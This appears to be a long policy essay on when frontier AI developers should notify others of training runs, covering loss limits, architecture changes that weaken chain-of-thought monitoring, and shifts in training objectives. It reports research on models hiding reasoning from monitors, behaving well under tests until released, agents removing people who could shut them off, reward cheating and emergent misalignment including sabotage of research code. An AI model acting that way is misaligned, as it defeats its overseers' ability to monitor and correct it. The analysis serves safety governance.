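Pachocki proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses one. They would also adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out. Further limits would follow. Stopping at a limit goes well beyond giving notice. But a developer that has promised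 not to cross a limit must forecast whether its next run will cross it, and it could share that forecast in a notice.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes:

- Different companies' figures are difficult to compare.
- Loss is remote from tests that anyone could act on. A loss of 0.70 does not tell an official whether a model can break into a power station.
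- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, presumably the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since some of what people write is unpredictable.

The size of any jump depends on where the floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 23% of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.65, the same step closes 55%. A regulator therefore would not know whether a trigger of "0.06 lower than the last model" meant a moderate improvement or more than half of the improvement still available.

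Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", a steadier reference point than the industry frontier because people do not improve much from one year to the next. They would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold, and they refer to perplexity as a measure. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the essay does call the limits "evolving", and whoever decides how they evolve holds most of the power. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, the sort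 of event a rival would want to hear about when it happens.

### One company's 0.76 is not another's

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the exchange of such data. However, he warned that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

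Part of the problem is that loss per token depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any common limit.

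OpenAI employees answered that the essay was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy at least for tokens, since dividing by characters gives both companies in the example 0.30. Agreeing on test data takes more cooperation, although Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared set fairly easily. Even OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable across models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that they do not correct for a change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

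A shared limit is unfair if companies measure it differently, but this matters less for notices, which can rely on each developer's own history. The same blog post argues that the change in loss within one family of models matters most at first. A rule could require notice when a developer expects its next model's loss to be a set percentage below the lowest it has reached so far. If the test data stays the same, that percentage is the same whether the company measures loss per token or per character.

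### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's more damaging objection uses OpenAI's own figures. He set them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. Faisal gives the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
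| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year in that period, so a difference of 0.002 equals about five weeks of progress. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's estimated frontier rate of 16.6 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a milder version of this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

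A trigger based on loss would have required notice of GPT-4.5 but not of o1 or o3, which both scored higher. A developer that builds a reasoning model on a network it has already pretrained has no new pretraining loss to report. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the minimum of a model's abilities but not the maximum.

Kaplan used only seven models, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and chose them to make a point. Ivanov tested the relationship more systematically in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the ability index from that loss and the release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. With loss held constant,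 ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the frontier of such models. Improvement at constant loss was thus 52% as fast as the frontier's, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

So loss is very informative, but a trigger based on loss alone would miss roughly half the progress. The share it misses could be higher at the leading companies. At 6.9 points a year, a gain of 22 points with no change in loss would take more than three years, but OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about eleven months. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the switch to reasoning, which was the largest jump of this kind. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers well to closed models, especially if a cap on loss pushed all the effort into post-training.

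Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and the Rupture Brief quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Companies could use the wait to find better training methods, too. Larsen and colleagues share the worry about these stored-up improvements, because a company that left the agreement, or a thief, could use them all at once. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a cap because they think an incomplete standard is better than none and the agreement's members could add to it.

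A duty to notify gives developers much less incentive to rearrange their research, since they gain little by avoiding a letter. But a loss threshold would still miss the same runs. If Larsen and colleagues are right about the AI researcher, the most important run of the decade could go ahead without crossing any loss threshold.

A fall in loss is still worth reporting. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge, post training as letting the model get at it, and the software around the model as letting it apply that knowledge. On this view, GPT-4.5 was a better foundation that OpenAI had not yet built much on. Recipients of a notice about it would have had reason to expect more from its successors, even though o1 was already the stronger model.

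Kaplan would replace the single cap with several measures. Faisal describes them as an ability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would confirm the results. These measures are much closer to what others need to be warned about, but the score and the evasion tests require a finished or nearly finished model. A developer could use those two to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but they come too late for a notice before training.

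### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast loss well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth power law as compute increased. Each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, cut loss by about 11%. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for loss with three terms: a constant floor, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as data increases. Their results implied that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. To check, they used the same compute as DeepMind's best model to train one a quarter of its size on over four times as much text, and the smaller model performed better.

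OpenAI applied this to GPT-4. Shortly after the run began, its researchers accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss on the company's internal code, the same kind of test that Pachocki now proposes. A developer could therefore state an expected loss in a notice before training and usually be close.

Particular skills are harder to predict. OpenAI also predicted, mostly successfully, what share of certain programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But it reported another test on which larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. That test asked models to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off.

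Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases of sudden jumps in ability in 2022. In three-digit addition, for example, accuracy stayed close to zero across a wide range of small model sizes, then rose sharply in larger models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which can turn a gradual improvement in skill into a sharp rise in the score. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, succeeds on about 1% of answers. At 95% per token, it succeeds on about 36%.

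Schaeffer's point helps a forecaster who can measure the gradual quantity in small models. It is less reassuring to the recipient of a notice, because many real tasks work like the strict scoring. For example, a network attack that requires 20 steps fails if any step fails.

An average over all tokens also hides rare skills. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and a model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance to a 99% chance, the average loss falls by less than 0.0005, about a quarter of the small spread among GPT-4o, o1 and o3. A developer could forecast total loss to three decimal places and still not know that the model was about to acquire this skill.

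OpenAI's published loss curve gives a recent example of the same ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. According to the blog post that quotes him, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while post-training improved OpenAI's models enormously. Models then began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, and Pachocki does not claim to know what comes next.

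Loss itself can also surprise people who extrapolate by date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss were 0.90 that February, the old trend would put it at 0.88 by December and the new trend would put it at 0.77.

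The change of pace may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results somewhat weaken that second explanation, because they barely changed when the test text was ordinary web pages instead of code.

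If the acceleration is real, it need not contradict the scaling laws. A developer can use those laws to predict the loss from a given amount of compute with given methods, but not to predict which methods it will have next year. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. Until companies publish such plots, a developer can forecast its own next run much better than outsiders can, so recipients would learn something from its notice that they could not work out themselves.

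### Turning a forecast into a duty

A trigger based on whether a run is "expected" to bring a jump in ability can miss runs with a substantial chance of one. Suppose the best known model scores 150 on the ability index, and a developer's central forecast for its next run is 145, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If "expected" means "more likely than not", the developer does not have to give notice, even though its model has about a 16% chance of scoring above 150. If any chance above 1% justifies a notice, this developer should give one whenever its central forecast is above about 138. A trigger should therefore cover runs that *could* bring a jump, and specify how probable the jump must be to require notice.

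This wording also accounts for uncertainty. A developer trying an unfamiliar method faces a wider spread of outcomes, so it would have to give notice at a lower central forecast than a developer repeating a familiar one. However, outsiders would find it hard to dispute the developer's estimate of the spread, and a developer that wanted to avoid giving notice could claim to be very confident in its forecast.

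For pretraining, a rule could require developers to report the loss they expect and the compute and methods behind the estimate, and to give notice when that loss is far enough below their previous best. Post-training needs its own condition because no published curve for reinforcement learning has a track record comparable to that of the pretraining scaling laws, and the jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much post-training can raise ability. Developers could give notice of any post-training effort much larger than their last one, then report ability scores from versions of the model saved during it.

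Those interim scores matter because a forecast can be wrong in good faith. A developer that expected a score of 140 but gets a model that scores 155 has not broken a rule based only on expectations before the run. Unless the trigger applies again when the first surprising test result comes in, unforeseen jumps will go unreported.

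## Notify when the model's architecture changes

A trigger based on architecture would require notice of some models that triggers based on compute or ability would not cover. Developers test whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch the model misbehaving. A good result is evidence about that model and, more loosely, about others built the same way. The result no longer applies if the next model does much of its reasoning without writing it out, even if that model took less compute to train and scores no higher on ability tests.

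*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) shows that evidence of a model's safety can depend on its design. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to the paper, a safety case based on reading a model's reasoning requires the best AI systems to keep resembling today's language models, which reason in readable text. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the paper's fallback is to train a second model to translate it.

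### Written and unwritten reasoning

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises long lists of numbers, called vectors, and sends them to the next. After the last layer, the model picks a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through that token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the written text, known as the chain of thought.

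A model's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but models learn human language habits in pretraining and by default use words in roughly their ordinary sense. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which Korbak and colleagues consider a weaker basis for monitoring.

Researchers have found two ways for a model to reason without writing out its steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one, in which the model feeds the vector from its top layer straight back in as input instead of turning it into a token. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written word tends to commit the model to one. The experiments used GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters.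 On logic puzzles that required searching through a web of invented facts, the model trained this way got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% when trained to write its reasoning, and it generated less than a third as many tokens. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%.

The other method is to send the vectors through the same block of layers several times before the model writes its next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, describes a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests improved, sometimes dramatically, as the researchers let it loop more, up to the point where it used about as much computing per token as a 50-billion-parameter model. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2019. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026)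 notes that, unlike written reasoning and fed-back vectors, looping has the practical advantage of not lengthening the sequence the model has to process.

Geiping's run was tiny compared with compute thresholds. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.5 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹¹), or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is too low, because the model uses each looped parameter several times per token. But even if every token had required as much compute as in a 50-billion-parameter model, the total would have been 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the EU threshold. The model was no danger to anyone, and its makers called it a proof of concept. The run mattered because somebody might later do the same thing at scale. Published experiments stayed small for another year, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (February 2026) used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

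### The public learned about Astra from a leak

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in Astra, a model it was about to release. The technique applies to part of the architecture and can reduce the computing needed for each prompt (Fortune, 2026). *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) collected reactions to the report, including that of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that the report, if accurate, might describe the worst setback for AI safety so far.

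Pachocki replied for OpenAI that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write something down. GPT-4 could not do much in one step, so Hashim reads the reply as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny the looping. His figure is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders learned only that Astra's was at most twice an unknown number.

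OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model two days after the leak, does not describe the architecture in its section on training. It reports at length that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When researchers told models how to word their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning text this well may also be able to keep incriminating material out of it.

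The card also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra could manage with its written reasoning switched off had grown about tenfold. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that GPT-5.5 without written reasoning succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than three years.

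Whether looping caused any of this is disputed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, by then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the fall in monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent. Raschka also questioned whether looped layers have anything to do with hidden reasoning. Most of the fall came from Astra writing less, and on several tests the gap with its predecessor largely closed when both wrote at similar length. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could take the reasoning needed for a task and hide it inside unrelated text. But much else changed between the two models, and outsiders cannot separate the causes without a description of the architecture.

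### What companies have agreed to disclose

The 2025 position paper by Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues recommends that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results and use them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. It also suggests that they consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks monitorable reasoning, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. This record would appear only after the decision had been made, and there might be no record at all if the company kept the model for internal use.

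Later commitments also concern test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers report monitorability scores "as appropriate". Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced that OpenAI would report how well its models can control their reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the Astra figures above come from that practice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four indicators it recommends. The Astra card says OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but does not specify the limit. No leading developer appears to have promised to announce a change of architecture before making it.

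A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies regularly report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, which would be close to an architecture notice. Google DeepMind researchers had defined this measure earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

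Depth can be roughly counted in layers, though the actual measure counts finer steps. A model with 100 layers that writes a token after every pass has a depth of 100. If it runs 50 of its layers four times and the rest once, its depth is 50 + 4 × 50, or 250. If it instead feeds vectors back for 20 passes before writing a token, its depth can reach 20 × 100, or 2,000.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. This would exclude the GPT-2 experiments and most academic work. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can more easily abandon a hard-to-monitor design early in development. Outside evaluators would verify the reports but would not have to see the designs, since interviews with employees and a whistleblowing channel might be enough.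 Companies could state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which anyone can calculate. Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 also gave a multiple, but of a reference point that nobody outside the company could check.

Most of these reports would describe models that already exist. For earlier warning, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into architectures that allow more reasoning that models don't write out. This could reveal a shift toward these architectures well before any large training run.

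### Treaty controls on research methods

The closest thing to a treaty trigger based on architecture is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Besides setting the compute thresholds compared above, the draft restricts research, because better methods would keep raising ability even if nobody used more compute. It cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. The treaty's members would have time to adjust the thresholds if methods improved steadily, but a jump like that could come with little warning.

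Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would greatly increase general ability or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop it. It also covers training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to that body for review. This resembles a standing duty of notice that applies to research instead of a training run. Under Article IX, each state would also set up a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident.

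In the medium-sized runs that the draft treaty still allows, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist, and would treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. A whitelist removes the need to define "new architecture", because any method not on the list counts as new. This suits a treaty meant to stop progress, but using it to trigger notices in a fast-moving industry would produce a great many of them.

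The version on the website If Anyone Builds It is wider still. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that raises ability or efficiency, however small the gain. The definitions in Article II expressly include architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, so research into a slightly better way of splitting text would be restricted. Article IV loosens this for approved runs. The treaty's agency would agree in advance to a set of small modifications, and developers would report them as they made them.

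Both texts select changes by their effect on ability or efficiency, not on safety evidence. They might not cover an architecture that made reasoning unreadable without making the model any better. Scher's draft does restrict research that undermines verification, but only verification of compliance with the treaty, such as checks on how people use chips.

### Which changes deserve a notice

A rule requiring notice of every new architecture would cover many changes that matter little for safety. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many alternative blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The mixture-of-experts design was a large structural change that made models much cheaper to train and run. But information still passes through the layers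 only once before the model writes each token, so the opaque depth is no greater than in an ordinary model with the same number of layers. Evidence that depends on written reasoning therefore mostly still applies to the new model. The rule would also require many needless notices about the smaller design changes that developers routinely make.

Measuring depth removes most of that clutter, but small steps can still add up. If a developer must give notice only when a model is more than twice as deep as the previous one, four successive increases of 50% would make its models about five times as deep without any notice. Comparing each model with a fixed reference solves this, and the natural reference is the last model whose monitorability outsiders properly tested.

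A developer can increase the number of loops in a looped model after training, without adding parameters or starting a new training run. A notice about a training run would therefore need to give the largest number of loops the developer intends to use, and the developer would have to report any later increase separately.

A regulator could list the changes that require notice: looped layers above a certain depth, vectors fed back as input, and agents that communicate in vectors instead of text. Developers can check a run against such a list before starting it. But the list covers only what its drafters have thought of, and it can require notice even when a listed technique is used harmlessly.

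The alternative is to require notice when a planned change would invalidate evidence the developer relies on for safety. Each developer would publish its main safety claims and the conditions they depend on. One claim might be that a model cannot carry out complex sabotage without writing down its plan, as long as its opaque depth stays below some figure. Before a run, the developer would check whether the new design still met the conditions. A mixture-of-experts model would usually meet them, but a heavily looped one would not. The test would also cover changes unrelated to architecture, such as applying rewards to the reasoning text.

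A debate about banning latent reasoning shows the risks of each approach. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposes judging by results. Companies would use a model internally only if it still failed at sophisticated sabotage under a monitor's watch after researchers had done their best to bring out its abilities. A company could adopt latent reasoning if it found another way to monitor the model. A reply argues for restricting the architecture itself, because by the time test results come in, the company has paid for the model and badly wants to use it, so it will tend to interpret ambiguous results in favour of release. The tests also cover only the misbehaviour people thought to look for. And a new architecture might at first change only how fast unwritten reasoning improves, so that the damage would take several generations of models to appear.

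These objections are serious for a rule that decides whether a company may use a model. For notices, they are mainly a reason to base the decision on the model's design, before results exist, which the evidence test allows if its conditions concern design. The test's main weakness is that a developer with few safety claims has few that a change could invalidate, so the most careless company would send the fewest notices. A regulator could fix this by setting minimum conditions for everyone, which would closely resemble the list of named changes. The sensible arrangement is probably a short common list, with each developer's own evidence covering what the list leaves out.

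A limit set at twice GPT-4's depth would not have required a notice for Astra if Astra's depth is below that. If OpenAI is right that Astra lost monitorability because it was more intelligent, no architectural condition would have detected the loss, and only tests during or after training could have.

New evidence could also make latent reasoning less alarming. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a technique developed at Anthropic that reveals concepts a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning that never appears in its output. If such methods became reliable, a developer could argue that a latent-reasoning model could still be monitored. The developer would first have to show that the methods work on the new architecture. Notice before the run would give outside researchers time to prepare that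 test.

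## Notify when the training objective changes

A developer can make a model behave very differently by changing what training rewards, even if its size and architecture stay the same. A network trained to imitate people will mostly act as people do. If its developer then rewards it for passing tests or earning money, it learns whatever methods bring those results, including ones no person would have shown it. A trigger based on the training objective would require the developer to notify others of that change.

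Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Predicting human writing very well may take more cognitive capacity than the writers had. A model that only imitates people mostly leaves this extra capacity unused, because its output is only as competent as a person's. Retraining the model toward another goal might use the extra capacity, though Cohen was unsure how easy that would be. If it is easy, the dangerous step could come long after the expensive pretraining run and cost far less.

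### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Early language models only predicted text. Around 2022, developers added training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and developers reward the model for the kind people prefer. The reward usually covers one answer of a few hundred words. Developers reward reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, for results that software can check, such as a correct sum.

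Developers now apply the same idea to long jobs. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of a coding model released in May 2026, a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It is hard to tell from one score at the end which decision helped, so Cursor also gives the model feedback at the point where it went wrong.

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, still found that AI companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. The published figures have since risen. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop language models, reports about 1.4 million GPU hours of reinforcement learning in one full pipeline, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from February 2026, describes a model trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning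 as its predecessor, on the same pretrained base. Its post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. Neither figure comes from one of the largest companies, whose figures outsiders can mostly only guess. But SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, which would mean that 18 months of gains came from post-training.

The share may not keep rising at this pace. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases because they started from almost nothing. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten adds only 9% to a model's total training compute if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half.

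Models learn especially slowly from long tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that a pass-or-fail task of more than a million tokens gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens it writes. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model much from scratch, but it is weaker evidence against Cohen's worry, since redirecting abilities a model already has may take very little information.

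### Agents that plan ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, proposed rules for what it calls long-term planning agents. The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The paper's central example is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon. A model trained only to imitate human text would not qualify, however large it was.

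Cohen's short argument for worrying about these agents is that an advanced reinforcement learner will be very good at getting reward, and that making sure of future reward requires removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. The longer argument, from an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information whenever the expected benefit outweighs the reward it gives up. It also assumes that the agent cannot rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would get it more reward, that it can test this without giving up much reward, and that it has some course of action by which it could expect to take over.

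The assumption about tampering is probably the easiest to dispute. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. A model first trained on human text might pick up some of that reluctance. Cohen answers that reinforcement learning selects for whatever gets reward, so an agent open to different explanations of where reward comes from should perform better.

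In Cohen's view, safety tests do not settle the question, because a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous. If the chance is fake and the agent notices, it has every reason to behave well until it is released. Even hundreds of papers showing that fake tests work on the best agents of the day would be irrelevant to the first agent able to recognise a test.

Cohen and his co-authors therefore want a ban. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, quotes them as saying that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build one, and mandatory reporting to prevent unlawful development. A regulator applying their definition would need to know what the developer designed the system to pursue, over what period and with what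 resources, and a FLOP count measures only some of those resources.

"Sufficiently capable" still needs a measure. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the resources and training regime that would produce them. FLOP could be a crude proxy, with an exemption for pure imitators. In 2024, Cohen put the threshold anywhere from 10 to the "20 something" to 10 to the "30 something", and accepts that any such threshold would stop some harmless systems.

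Osogami (2025) objects in *Position* that the *Science* article's only specific criterion for dangerous capability is compute, while agents increasingly gain ability by reasoning and searching as they work. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, sequences of *T* actions become acceptable once there is enough evidence that sequences of *T* − 1 carry very low risk.

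That induction is less cautious than it looks, because a regulator could go from ten actions to a million without approving a large step, and an agent waiting to misbehave would pass every time. Osogami acknowledges that agents might behave well until a chosen date. The limit also applies to deployment, which comes after training, but a developer planning a run should already know roughly how long it wants the agent to work alone.

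Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency separately from intelligence. They divide it into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Probes of the model's internal activations would estimate all three, which developers could then reduce. Boddy and Joseph had not yet tested this method on real agents, and it needs a trained model to probe. Hadfield is more tentative about bans in a later co-written paper, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which leaves open whether some agents are too dangerous to allow into markets at all.

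Much depends on whether current models already meet the definition. In 2024, Cohen classed chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating text. Composer 1.5 is harder to describe that way because it used more compute in post-training than in pretraining, although its tasks are still short compared with a company's plans for the year. Cohen (2026) argued in a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, that AI companies may be heading toward the problem. The known remedies, including imitation and short horizons, seem to make systems less capable, so Cohen expects that avoiding a race will require international coordination. A company that used these remedies despite the loss in capability would badly want to be notified when a rival stopped using them.

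### Small changes in training data

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour well outside the subject it was trained on. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and the original model never did. When the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause.

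Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that they found it by accident. Others have since produced it with different data, training algorithms and objectives. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging research code. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the misbehavior elsewhere, though they still cheated.

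The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between experiments. In the usual test, a fine-tuned model answers eight open questions many times, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, applied the test to models trained on harmless data. Misaligned answers made up 5.88% of coherent answers (54 of 918) after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% (47 of 1,039) after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

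Harmless data may disturb a model this much, or the test may be measuring something less serious than misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, partly support the second explanation. They warn that the usual misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

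*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. Once they had matched the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gave a more worrying explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the internal structures behind a model's earlier safety training. The effect is well established, but its size and durability are still uncertain.

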